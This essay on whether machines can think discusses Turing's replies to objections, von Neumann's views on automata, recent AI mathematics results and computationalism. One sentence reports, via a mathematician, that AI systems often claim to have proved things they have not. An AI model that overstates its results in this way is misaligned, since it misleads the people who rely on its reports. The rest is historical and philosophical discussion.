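The "heads in the sand" objection is that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they can't. Turing admitted that people seldom put it so openly, but he thought it affected most of those who considered the subject. He argued that people like to believe they are superior to the rest of creation, and would prefer to be *necessarily* superior because then they could not lose their commanding position. He thought this feeling helped explain why the theological objection was popular. He also expected the feeling to be strong among intellectuals, who value thinking more than other people do and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it.

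Turing didn't think the argument substantial enough to need refuting. He wrote that consolation would be more appropriate, and that people should perhaps seek it in the transmigration of souls.

Turing was right not to attempt a refutation of the objection from fear, because it contains no reasoning to correct. How bad an outcome would be has no bearing on whether it can happen, and an engineer's hope of building a thinking machine is no better as evidence. Dread can support the conclusion that people ought not to build such machines, but that conclusion matters only if they might succeed. Turing's remarks on motive don't weaken the other objections, since someone who hates the idea of a thinking machine may still have a sound argument against its possibility.

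### Missing abilities

Many critics granted that machines could do everything Turing had mentioned but insisted that there was something else no machine would ever do. The examples Turing collected included being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, using words properly and doing something really new.

Critics usually offered no support for such claims, so Turing tried to explain where they came from. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, finds them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for even a slightly different one, and concludes, mostly without noticing, that all machines must be like this. Turing thought that many of these limits came from the very small storage capacity of the machines people knew. He recalled that a few years earlier, when hardly anyone had heard of digital computers, people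 often reacted with disbelief if told the computers' properties but not how they were built.

A critic in 1950 could fairly have asked to see one witty machine before believing that machines could be witty, since inferring a rule from past cases is not foolish in itself. Turing replied that such inferences are reliable only when the sample is wide enough. His example was that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Meeting more English speakers would not correct their mistake, just as people would learn little about what a computer with a large memory could do from studying more typewriters and steam engines.

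This removes the critics' reason for their belief, but it doesn't show they are wrong. A machine might still be unable to do X for a reason nobody has found. Each ability needs its own argument, and Turing discussed only a few.

Turing was too quick to treat the complaint that machines lack variety in their behaviour as just a way of saying that they lack storage. A large store makes varied behaviour possible, but a program still has to use it. The Manchester computer already had an astronomical number of possible states, yet its behaviour was far less varied than a small child's.

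Some people claimed that machines can't make mistakes. Turing found this a curious complaint and asked whether machines were any the worse for it. He thought the claim confused two kinds of error. An error of functioning happens when an electrical or mechanical fault makes a machine behave differently from its design. Philosophers usually ignore such faults and discuss an abstract machine, which can't have them by definition. An error of conclusion happens when a machine outputs a false statement. A machine with no faults could still type "0 = 1" repeatedly. A machine that drew general conclusions from its observations would also sometimes be wrong, for the same reasons that people are.

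Turing expected a machine that had learned its skills to make mistakes without special programming, because learned processes never give complete certainty. Present systems do make such mistakes. According to the number theorist Melanie Matchett Wood, many mathematicians know from personal experience that these systems often claim to have proved something when they haven't.

Another alleged disability was that a machine can't be the subject of its own thought. Turing pointed out that people who work with computers already speak of a machine's subject matter. If a machine is solving the equation *x*<sup>2</sup> − 40*x* − 11 = 0, that equation is its subject matter at that moment. A machine could be its own subject matter in the same sense, because it could help write its own programs, predict how a change in its structure would affect it, and modify itself as Turing had described in 1947.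 He expected all this in the near future.

That answers critics who think a machine can't process information about itself, but not those who mean that it can't be aware of itself. Turing suspected that many claims that machines lack some ability were disguised forms of the argument from consciousness. When he described a method by which a machine might do one of these things, his critics were unimpressed, because they thought any mechanical method must be "rather base".

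Turing thought it might be possible to build a machine that enjoyed strawberries and cream, but that it would be idiotic to try. In his view, a machine's inability to enjoy them mattered only because it contributed to other inabilities, such as the difficulty of a machine and a person being friends the way two people are.

### Lady Lovelace's objection

Turing included doing something really new in his list of abilities that machines were said to lack, but he discussed it separately. Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, had raised the question of originality in her 1843 notes on Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine. In a passage that the BBC's *A Point of View* quotes at length, she warned against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow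 analysis but had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths".

Turing cited Lovelace's words from a book by Douglas Hartree, a physicist and computer pioneer at Cambridge who disagreed with him about what computers were. In *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, Gonçalves traces their dispute from 1946 to 1951 and describes how heated the subject was. One side wanted "fair play" for machines, while the other associated such talk with a fashion for decrying human reason that "leads straight to Nazism".

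Yet Hartree's comment on Lovelace was mild. He wrote that her remark did not rule out electronic equipment that could "think for itself" or acquire something like a conditioned reflex as a basis for learning. He called the question of whether such equipment was possible in principle exciting, and said only that the machines built or planned at the time did not seem to have this property.

Turing agreed entirely and added an argument from universality. If some discrete-state machine can think for itself, then the Analytical Engine, being universal, could in principle have mimicked it. Lovelace may therefore have been right about every program she knew of and still wrong about what the engine could do. However, the argument assumes that such a machine is possible, so it doesn't show that any machine can originate anything.

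Turing considered two versions of Lady Lovelace's objection. One is that a machine can never do anything really new. He answered that people cannot be certain their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught or come from following well-known general principles. This is a fair warning against holding machines to a standard that people would also fail, but it gives no example of a machine doing something new.

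He preferred the other version, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He said that machines surprised him very often, mainly because he worked out what to expect hastily and carelessly. He might assume that the voltage at two points was the same, forget that he had assumed it, and then be astonished by the result. He believed that people who thought machines could not surprise us were wrongly assuming that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact, a mistake to which philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone. Working out those consequences can be hard and valuable.

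This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a program's results must be obvious to the person who wrote it. But a surprising result need not be original, because surprise depends on what the observer expected and originality depends on where the idea came from. Dice often surprise us but originate nothing. If Turing had checked his voltages, the same machine would have behaved the same way without surprising anyone. A commentary from the University of Birmingham calls his translation of "originate" into "surprise" peculiar, and notes that he gave a rather different answer when he discussed learning machines.

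That later answer is better because it deals with what Lovelace actually wrote. A person doing an ordinary computation tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment, but the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what happens inside it. If the machine then does something useful that its teacher could not have specified, it has done more than anyone knew how to order it to perform, though no machine had clearly done this by 1950.

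### A test from mathematics

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Mathematics is a good test of originality because experts can check the result and search the literature for earlier versions of the idea. Lovelace had also said specifically that the Analytical Engine could not anticipate mathematical truths.

Erdős wanted to know how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Equally spaced points in a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. On a grid of whole numbers, each point well inside has twelve others at distance 5, because 25 is both 5<sup>2</sup> + 0<sup>2</sup> and 3<sup>2</sup> + 4<sup>2</sup>. Shrinking a large grid by a factor of five turns these into unit distances and gives about 6*n* pairs. Distances whose squares are sums of two squares in more ways give even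 more pairs, and Erdős used them to get *n*<sup>1 + *c*/log log *n*</sup> pairs for some constant *c*. That exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount.

The model found arrangements that do. For infinitely many values of *n*, they have at least *n*<sup>1 + δ</sup> unit distances, where δ is a fixed positive number. OpenAI (2026) reports that Will Sawin of Princeton later showed that δ can be 0.014. The company says its staff were testing a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and that the model had not been trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem.

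Nine outside mathematicians explained the proof and gave their opinions of it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes. The model instead fixed the set of primes and used number systems that need more and more coordinates. It then used established theorems to show that suitable systems exist, and mapped their points into the plane.

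The nine disagreed about how original this was. Arul Shankar, a number theorist, thought it showed that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas". He had read the model's written reasoning, which was mostly a search for a counterexample, although nearly everyone believed the conjecture. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, called the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of the old one. He thought people had missed it because it was unlikely that a good mathematician would spend serious time trying to disprove something Erdős believed, think other number systems worth exploring, and also know the right part of number theory. He credited the model with superhuman patience and wide technical knowledge.

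Sawin's comments make the step look less natural. Replacing the Gaussian integers with any other single system of the suitable kind gives essentially Erdős's bound again. Nothing in the calculation suggests that the choice of system matters, so a mathematician who tried the obvious generalisation would have had good reason to stop. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the number of coordinates grow, but he found the idea "very scary". He warned against calling a finished proof obvious.

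Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. For this proof, the list might begin with "look for a counterexample", and a later hint would be to try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes bounded. He guessed that the whole list would be fairly short. A proof with a major new idea would have needed a longer one. He had been relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, but he would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation.

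Wood doubted that the result showed as much about AI as people might think. She believed that if someone had assembled the right experts a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one. She also pointed out that we can't learn how often models fail from the proof's success, and that the model's paper left out closely related earlier work. Colleagues assume that a human author who does this didn't know the work, but a model is in some sense familiar with all of it.

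Another system later provided some evidence that the idea could be reached from existing knowledge. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same problem without internet access. After fifteen rounds of exploration, the model arrived at the same central design. However, the researchers started this run after OpenAI's result, so they already knew a counterexample existed.

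The case refutes Lovelace's sentence as applied to present machines. People built the model and gave it the problem, but nobody knew how to order it to produce this construction. Alon and colleagues trace the main ingredients to earlier papers, so one can still say that the model only combined published ideas. But mathematicians regularly earn credit for such combinations, and Turing's remark about the teacher's seed applies to their work as well. The disproof does not show that a model can found a new theory. Bloom noted that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools of the kind a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

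In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the approach and that Claude supplied key steps, some of which he admitted he didn't yet fully understand. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he ran four machine checks, which found no errors. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library also certified both the statement and the proof.

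It is harder to say whose idea this proof was, because a person set its direction. But Alpöge can't have ordered the machine to take steps he didn't understand.

People chose the problem in both cases, so neither result shows whether a machine can come up with a question worth asking. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at that too. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* argues that judging which problems are worth solving will become the scarce resource, since a program could produce hundreds of thousands of new variations on a theorem that add almost nothing to knowledge.

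### Telepathy

The last objection Turing considered was based on extra-sensory perception, in which he included telepathy, clairvoyance, precognition (seeing the future) and psychokinesis (moving things by thought). He considered the argument quite a strong one. He wrote that these phenomena seem to deny all our usual scientific ideas and that he would have liked to discredit them, but that the statistical evidence, at least for telepathy, was "overwhelming".

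In Turing's example, an interrogator holds up playing cards and asks each player to name the suit. A man with telepathic powers is right 130 times out of 400. A computer can only guess and is right 104 times, close to the 100 expected by chance. Guessing would produce a score of 130 or higher in fewer than one in a thousand such tests, so the interrogator can tell which player is the man. Turing added that if the computer guesses using a random number generator, the interrogator's own psychokinesis might affect the generator and raise the computer's score.

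Turing proposed putting the players in a "telepathy-proof room". This might rescue the game, but it doesn't meet the objection. If telepathy is real and people use it in thinking, the room only stops them from showing an ability that the computer lacks. And no one could know how to build such a room without knowing how telepathy works. Turing saw part of the difficulty. He remarked that many scientific theories remain workable if one forgets about extra-sensory perception, but he feared that it might be especially relevant to thinking.

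Telepathy was a more respectable subject then than it is now. Moravec, in *Ghosts among the philosophers*, describes Cambridge, where Turing had studied, as a hotbed of psychical research as well as the home of analytic philosophy. Turing did not name the experiments that had convinced him, but he was probably thinking of Samuel Soal's, and perhaps of J. B. Rhine's in the United States. Soal, a mathematics teacher at a British university, had tested 160 people in more than 120,000 card guesses and found no evidence of telepathy. He then reported remarkable scores from two subjects, Basil Shackleton and Gloria Stewart.

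Soal had faked his results. A witness named Albert reported seeing him change figures during a sitting, and later analysis found signs that someone had changed ones into fours and fives to turn misses into hits. The Skeptic's *From the archive* recounts that nearly all the parapsychologists who commented still rejected the idea of fraud. In 1978 Betty Markwick published a study of the supposedly random digits that had determined the cards. *The ESP Experiments of Soal* describes her finding that Soal had repeatedly used the same long sequences with extra digits inserted, and that these extra digits matched his subjects' hits remarkably often. Without them the scores fell to chance. Even *Samuel George Soal*, in the Society for Psychical Research's Psi Encyclopedia, now says that he systematically faked his results.

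One fraud doesn't disprove telepathy, and Rao and Palmer (1987) argued in *The anomaly called psi* that cheating, sensory cues and experimental error could not reasonably explain a later series of experiments. Most scientists still see no good evidence that telepathy exists. If they are right, people have no telepathic ability for a computer to match, and Turing's test doesn't need the telepathy-proof room he proposed.

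## Von Neumann on what automata can do in principle

On 20 September 1948, two years before Turing's paper appeared in *Mind*, von Neumann spoke in Pasadena at the Hixon Symposium, a meeting on the brain and behaviour. He argued that a mechanism can do anything that people can fully describe, so nobody can rule out a thinking machine by pointing to a particular thing that brains do, but he thought this settled much less than it seemed to.

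### Neurons as black boxes

Von Neumann separated the question of how a single neuron works from how many neurons together do what a brain does. He left the first question to physiologists and treated each neuron as a black box, assuming that it responds to definite inputs with definite outputs. He warned that success with this approach would be poor evidence that real neurons behave this way.

He then used his own broad version of McCulloch and Pitts's theorem to answer the sceptics. Some of them had tried to name particular functions of the nervous system, describe them completely, and show that no mechanism could perform them. Von Neumann said the theorem "puts an end to this", because a critic who describes a function completely has in effect specified a network that performs it. A difficulty in principle can remain only for behaviour that we also cannot describe.

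The physicist E. T. Jaynes (2003), in *Probability Theory*, recalls von Neumann making the same point at a talk on computers in Princeton. Someone in the audience objected that a mere machine can't really think. Von Neumann replied that if the questioner would say precisely what a machine could not do, he could always make a machine that did just that. This is one listener's recollection, published about half a century later, but it agrees closely with the Pasadena lecture.

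The reply depends on what counts as a precise description. A machine can carry out any procedure that is described completely, step by step, but a precise description of only the result is sometimes not enough. For example, "Say of every formula whether it is provable" is precise, yet Turing had proved in 1936 that no machine can do it. Von Neumann mentioned this proof in the lecture, so he can hardly have meant that a machine can deliver any result that someone can state.

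A narrower claim still holds, and it is enough to answer the critics von Neumann had in mind. If a person can distinguish only finitely many situations in a lifetime, and responds in finitely many distinguishable ways, then a finite table could list all the responses, and a finite network could carry out the table. The argument doesn't address the objection that a machine could give the same responses without thinking.

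### A network too large for the universe

Ralph Gerard, a physiologist in the audience, asked whether there was a catch in the condition that people must first put the problem into words. Von Neumann answered that the real difficulty was to do so in few enough words to read in a lifetime. He thought it quite likely that people could describe the outwardly visible functions of the nervous system within a humanly possible time, perhaps ten or twenty years, and then draw a network that performed all of them. But he asked whether they would have "lost the true problem in the process", because he suspected that this network would be much larger than a real brain, and possibly too large to fit into the physical universe.

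Suppose, for example, that a network has to report whether a picture contains a triangle, and each picture is a 20 by 20 grid of black or white squares. There are 2<sup>400</sup> such pictures, or about 10<sup>120</sup>. The crudest network has one neuron for each picture, which fires only for that picture, and an output neuron that fires whenever the neuron for a triangle picture fires. This network would work perfectly, but it would need far more neurons than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe.

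A much smaller network must exist, since people recognise triangles with a brain that fits inside a skull. But the theorem guarantees only that some network can do this, and doesn't provide a way to find a small one. Even when a task can be described briefly, building a machine to do it may be impractical, as it is for perfect chess.

Von Neumann therefore restated the problem. The network had to fit in the volume of the human brain and run on the energy the body can supply, and human genes had to be able to set it up. He wanted to know how the nervous system manages everything it does, rather than any one task, and how it avoids fatal breakdowns for decades.

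Rafael Lorente de Nó, who had trained as an anatomist, raised a related difficulty. He told von Neumann that he could remember what von Neumann had said, but that a McCulloch–Pitts automaton could not unless some change in it continued all the time. An automaton with that kind of memory, he argued, would not have the properties of our nervous system. Von Neumann agreed that one can make a memory out of switching elements, that it isn't very efficient, and that there were strong indications that nature does it some other way. This is a serious gap for someone who wants to know how brains work, but not for an engineer who only wants a machine that remembers.

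So the problem of size weakens the theorem as evidence that people could build a human-level machine in practice. But it isn't evidence that they couldn't, because the brain achieves human-level ability at a manageable size.

### Triangles and visual analogy

Von Neumann also doubted whether people could put all behaviour into words. He thought that any particular thing a person does can be described, though the description might be long, and that denying this would be a kind of "logical mysticism". But it doesn't follow that anyone could describe the whole of a person's behaviour.

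Von Neumann's example was the recognition of triangles. It is easy to say how an organism might identify any two straight-sided triangles as belonging to the same category, and easy to add that it also recognises triangles with curved sides, with sides only partly drawn, or shown only by shading. But the list keeps growing. He had a "vague and uncomfortable feeling" that a complete catalogue would be extremely long and unavoidably indefinite at its edges, though he thought someone might manage to write it.

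But recognizing triangles is a tiny part of the ability to see that two shapes are alike, which is itself a tiny part of what he called visual analogy, the general ability to see one thing as resembling another. Nobody, he said, would try to define visual analogy in any practical amount of space, or could even say whether a definition would take thousands of volumes, millions, or some number beyond all practical use. (This is hard to reconcile with the ten or twenty years he mentioned to Gerard, though he warned Gerard that his answer would be incomplete.) He suggested that the simplest description of visual analogy might be a description of the connections in the visual part of the brain. A real object might be the simplest description of itself, and a description in words or logical formulas might be longer and harder to use.

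If so, the theorem stops being useful. In simple cases people derive a network from a short rule, but the network in the visual brain might be shorter than any rule describing it. Von Neumann concluded that it might be futile to look for a precise verbal definition of visual analogy. He expected that logic would have to become more like neurology, much more than the reverse.

In the discussion, the psychologist Ward Halstead widened the difficulty, saying that almost no class of behaviour could yet be described as precisely as von Neumann described his machines. He added that it wasn't clear whether words such as "thinking", "learning" and "perception" stood for separate processes. He supposed that this was why von Neumann had not said which behaviours his automata were meant to simulate.

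Mathematicians later gave a precise meaning to the idea that an object can be its own simplest description. Muehlenbein, in *Artificial Intelligence and Neural Networks*, connects this idea with Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but most strings don't. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* binary digits but only 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 shorter strings that could serve as programs for them, so at least one string has no program shorter than itself. By the same counting, fewer than one string in 500 has a program shorter by ten digits or more.

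Muehlenbein calls this result almost the opposite of von Neumann's conjecture. It seems closer to a confirmation, because it shows that most objects have no shorter description. But it doesn't show that the brain is one of them, since brains are not random strings and grow under the direction of genes. Von Neumann himself supposed that a gene carries only general cues, not a complete description of what it helps to produce. A recipe for growing a visual brain and giving it experience might be much shorter than a list of its finished connections. In his discussion of visual analogy, von Neumann considered only descriptions of the finished thing. Turing's child machine was an attempt to work from a recipe.

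### The missing theory

Von Neumann believed that three things limited the automata of 1948. The parts were too bulky and too unreliable, and nobody had a proper theory of automata. The last obstacle was intellectual, and better materials would not remove it. Engineers had managed "in a rough, empirical manner" with machines of moderate size, but he saw every reason to expect this approach to fail with more elaborate ones. He thought people were unlikely to build anything much more complex than they already had without a very advanced theory of automata and information, and he called it inconceivable that they could build automata as complex as the human nervous system without one.

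Von Neumann didn't think existing logic could supply a theory of automata. Logicians ask whether a result can be reached in a finite number of steps, even if those steps would take longer than the lifetime of the universe, but someone building a machine needs it to finish in a practical amount of time. Logicians also assume that each step is correct, whereas every real component has some chance of failing. The new theory would have to count steps and allow for failures.

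Von Neumann expected such a theory to resemble thermodynamics, the physics of heat, which deals with the average behaviour of enormous numbers of particles. He also expected it to use mathematical analysis, the study of continuous quantities, which he considered the most successful part of mathematics. Formal logic deals only with yes-or-no values, so it has little contact with analysis.

### The test of trained networks

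Today's artificial neural networks test this prediction, because people built them without the theory he thought they would need. Such a network consists of many simple units, and numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the others. The weights start out random. A program shows the network an example, measures how far its output is from the right one, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this many millions of times.

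In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained a network with about 60 million weights on 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of a thousand categories. Given five guesses at each new photograph, the network missed the right category about 15 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for the next-best system in that year's competition. Nobody had given it a definition of a dog or a teapot. Present systems, such as the OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture, use much larger networks, and their developers still find out largely by trial what each one can do.

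This is strong evidence against von Neumann's claim about theory. He counted a vacuum tube and a neuron as one switching element each, and by that count the largest processor chips now have more elements than the ten billion neurons he attributed to the brain. A transistor is much simpler than a neuron, so the count does not show that these chips are as complex as brains, and his remark about the human nervous system has not been fully tested. But his more modest prediction was about machines much more complex than those of 1948, and engineers have built machines far beyond that level using the rough, empirical methods he expected to fail.

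Much of the theory von Neumann wanted did appear. Computer scientists now have a large theory of how many steps a problem requires. Muehlenbein adds the mathematical theory of learning, for which Leslie Valiant proposed a framework in 1984. The learner receives examples sorted by an unknown rule and must find a rule that is probably approximately correct. This means that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, its rule must misclassify less than a fraction ε of new cases, however small δ and ε are and however the examples are distributed. Theorists ask how many examples and steps this takes, which is the kind of question von Neumann wanted answered. But engineers did not derive today's networks from the answers.

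He wrongly assumed that people must understand an organisation before they can produce it. The people who write the short program that adjusts a network's weights understand that program completely, but they only partly understand the network that training produces.

The same networks support von Neumann's point about description. The closest anyone has come to a working definition of "looks like a dog" is a list of millions of numbers. Researchers can read all of those numbers, which physiologists can't do with a brain, but they can still explain only fragments of what a large network does. Von Neumann's forecast that logic would come to look more like neurology was a good one, because researchers study these networks much as physiologists study brains, by recording which units respond to which pictures and by switching parts off.

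The weights are not literally their own shortest description, though. Anyone with the training program, the photographs and the original random numbers could in principle produce them again, but the photographs take up more than a hundred gigabytes and the weights only about 240 megabytes. Song Han and colleagues at Stanford later compressed the weights to about 7 megabytes without making the network less accurate. This much shorter description was still a list of numbers that nobody could read as a definition.

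Von Neumann was also right that mathematical analysis would matter more than logic. The model neurons of 1943 either fire or don't, so a small change in a connection usually has no effect and occasionally has a sudden one. Modern networks use continuous quantities, so it is possible to calculate how a tiny change in each weight will affect the error, and training depends on this calculation.

### The letter to Wiener

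Two years before the lecture, von Neumann had complained about the theorem in a letter to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Istrail and Marcus quote the letter at length in *Turing and von Neumann's Brains and their Computers*. Von Neumann wrote that once one had absorbed the great contribution of Turing, Pitts and McCulloch, "the situation is rather worse than before". They had proved "in absolute and hopeless generality" that a suitable mechanism, and in particular a neural one, can do anything of the relevant kind. He concluded that people could not learn how an organism's nerves work from what the organism does, and would have to study the cells themselves under a microscope.

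The three-neuron network that fires when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is active shows what he meant. A different network does the same job with one neuron that detects "A or B", another that detects "A and B", and a third that the first excites and the second inhibits. Both networks use three neurons and respond after two steps. An observer who sees only the inputs and the output cannot tell them apart. In a brain, there are too many possible arrangements to count.

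Von Neumann had a low opinion of the neurological experiments then possible. Istrail and Marcus report that he compared them to investigating an electronic computer with a fire hose. The brain had a million times as many units as ENIAC, and its nerves worked together with a complicated system of hormones. He told Wiener that by starting with the human nervous system they had picked "the most complicated object under the sun – literally".

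The letter gives reason to doubt that thinking about formal networks can reveal how the brain works, but not that a human-level machine is possible. If very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, engineers don't have to find the one the brain uses.

### Did he turn against formal models?

Some writers think that von Neumann later rejected formal models of the mind altogether. Meyer (2020), in *John von Neumann's 1950s Change to Philosopher of Computation*, argues that he became an anti-formalist who no longer believed that logical formulas could describe reality, and that he rejected both Turing machines and formal neural networks as models of computation. The letter to Wiener seems to fit this account, as does a private discussion with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in Princeton in 1952. Carnap wanted to treat the concept of information separately from physics. According to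 Eckehart Köhler's *Why von Neumann Rejected Carnap's Dualism of Information Concepts*, von Neumann opposed him, and Carnap was so taken aback that he withheld a study of information from publication.

That dispute was about information, however, and one can hold that information belongs to physics and still use formal networks. Meyer also quotes a remark of von Neumann's about the networks themselves, but it doesn't support Meyer's argument. Von Neumann called the theorem "a very important insight" that simplifies matters enormously when a system is not very complicated, and only doubted whether it would still do so when the system was very complicated. This repeats the argument about visual analogy, and it limits the theorem's use. Meyer concedes that there is currently no evidence that von Neumann explicitly discussed his philosophy of computation.

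His later work counts against the idea of a conversion. In the 1948 lecture, after the letter to Wiener, he called the theorem probably the most significant result of the black-box method, and he still called for a new theory that would be "essentially logical". *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (Shannon, 1958) describes the networks in von Neumann's 1956 paper on building reliable machines from unreliable parts as somewhat like those of McCulloch and Pitts, with an added chance of error. His last, unfinished work on automata used an even more abstract model, a grid of squares that change state by fixed rules. When he joined the Atomic Energy Commission in 1955, he planned to keep working on automata in his own time, according to his wife's account in MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*.

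Von Neumann came to doubt that the brain uses anything like our logic. In the Silliman lectures, which he prepared for Yale but was too ill to give, he started from the fact that one computer can imitate another by translating the other's instructions into its own. He suggested that our mathematics might be a secondary language of this kind, running on top of a primary language that the nervous system uses. Shannon found his arguments that we know nothing about that primary language persuasive. In drawing this comparison with computers, von Neumann still thought of the brain as some kind of computing machine, but he had given up hope that existing logic would be enough to explain it.

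### Turing and von Neumann compared

Von Neumann and Turing knew each other's mathematics well. Istrail and Marcus report that von Neumann supported Turing for a Princeton fellowship in 1937 and the next year offered him a post as his assistant at $1,500 a year, which Turing turned down as war approached. By 1946 von Neumann required the people working on his computer to read *On Computable Numbers*. Turing advised readers of his ACE design to read it alongside von Neumann's report on a planned American machine. They seem to have worked separately on thinking machines. Turing's 1948 report was not published in his lifetime, and the letters that Istrail and Marcus cite are about mathematics and the progress of the two computer projects.

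Turing and von Neumann both relied on the universal machine, and both thought that a machine could carry out any behaviour that people can spell out step by step. They also saw that people can do things they can't put into words. Turing's 1948 remark about irregular verbs shows that he was aware of this difficulty, although Muehlenbein claims he missed it.

Turing proposed to let the machine learn, so that nobody would have to write the rules down. Von Neumann instead wanted a theory that would make systems of such complexity intelligible, and he didn't discuss teaching a machine in the Pasadena lecture. Muehlenbein says von Neumann was convinced that learning leads to endless enumeration, but that claim isn't in the lecture. The lecture's endless catalogue of triangles is a problem for someone trying to *describe* what people recognise, and a learner may never need the catalogue. The later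 history of neural networks favours Turing on this point, although the teaching he did by hand in 1948 had gone badly.

Turing and von Neumann also asked different questions. A computer succeeds in Turing's imitation game if it answers well enough, however it works inside. Von Neumann wanted to know how the brain's parts are organised so that a system of its size can do so much with so little energy. Matching the brain's outward behaviour with "just any kind of network" would not have answered that question.

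Unlike Turing, von Neumann was unwilling to give dates in 1948. Muehlenbein thinks Turing based his fifty-year prediction on his estimate that sixty people would need fifty years to do the programming. But Turing chose the number sixty himself, and by the same calculation 120 programmers would need only twenty-five years, so the calculation can't be what fixed the date. The only period von Neumann mentioned in Pasadena was the ten or twenty years he estimated to Gerard that it would take to write down what the nervous system visibly does. He expected the network derived from that description to be far too large to build.

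## The argument from cognitive science

Turing and von Neumann began with machines and asked how much of human thought they could reproduce. Cognitive science began with people. It took shape in the 1970s, when psychologists, linguists, philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists started to study the mind together, and many of them believed that people already think by computing. If so, a machine with human abilities would be a second example of something that already exists. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

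1. Human cognition is information processing that the brain carries out.
2. What matters to cognition is the organisation of this processing, and not the material that does it.
3. A suitable machine can have the same organisation.
4. Therefore a machine could have the same cognitive abilities.

The conclusion does follow, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise.

### Thinking as information processing

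Computationalism is the view that thinking is a kind of computation by the brain. Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, came close to this view in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). An engineer planning a bridge turns facts about loads and steel into numbers, calculates further numbers from them, and turns the results into instructions for the builders. Craik suggested that the nervous system similarly translates outside events into patterns of its own, derives further patterns, and translates these into actions or expectations. He compared this with Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of wheels and pulleys that looks nothing like the sea. It gives the height of future tides because its parts move in the same relation to one another as the components of the tide. An animal with a mental model of its surroundings can test a jump in it before trying the real one, and find that the gap is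 too wide.

The best reason for accepting the premise is that information explains behaviour that physical stimuli alone do not. Suppose one person hears that the last train leaves at nine, another reads it in print and a third reads it in Braille. All three hurry to the station, although sound waves, ink and raised dots have almost nothing physical in common. Psychologists can explain their behaviour by the message they received and what they already knew and wanted.

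Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University looked for experimental support by asking students to talk aloud while solving logic problems, then comparing their remarks with the steps of a program called the General Problem Solver. The remarks matched the program's steps for long stretches, though not everywhere. In 1976 Newell and Simon proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system is a machine that stores patterns standing for things, and builds, alters and erases structures made of these patterns. According to the hypothesis, anything with general intelligence will turn out to be such a system, and any such system that is large enough can become generally intelligent if organised in the right way. They compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, another broad claim that evidence could overturn.

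Connectionists, who model the mind with networks of simple units, doubted that thought works by rearranging word-like symbols. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to produce the past tense of English verbs without giving it any rules. It did well on many verbs that were not in its training data, and for a time it added "-ed" to irregular verbs, as young children do. Critics replied that this stage resulted from the order in which the researchers presented the verbs. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if thought uses symbols, because both thoughts are then built from the same parts, but a network might learn one without the other.

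Both sides in this dispute assumed that the brain computes and disagreed only about how. Researchers can therefore reject any particular theory of thinking and still accept computationalism. This makes computationalism a useful framework for research but also hard to test.

A good computer model of memory doesn't by itself show that remembering is computation. Astronomers model the planets on computers without supposing that planets calculate their orbits. Computationalists answer that brain states, unlike the states of a planet, stand for things, such as a face or the way home, and that the brain uses them because of what they stand for. The answer is plausible, but it depends on a theory of how a brain state comes to stand for anything, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

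### Organisation and material

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best-known reason for thinking that a mind doesn't have to be made of a particular material. In 1967 he considered the theory that pain is a particular physical state of the brain. An octopus can presumably feel pain, yet its nervous system evolved separately from ours and has a very different layout. For the theory to be true, there must be a physical state that people, reptiles and octopuses are always in when they feel pain, and only then. Putnam thought it much more likely that they share a way of being organised.

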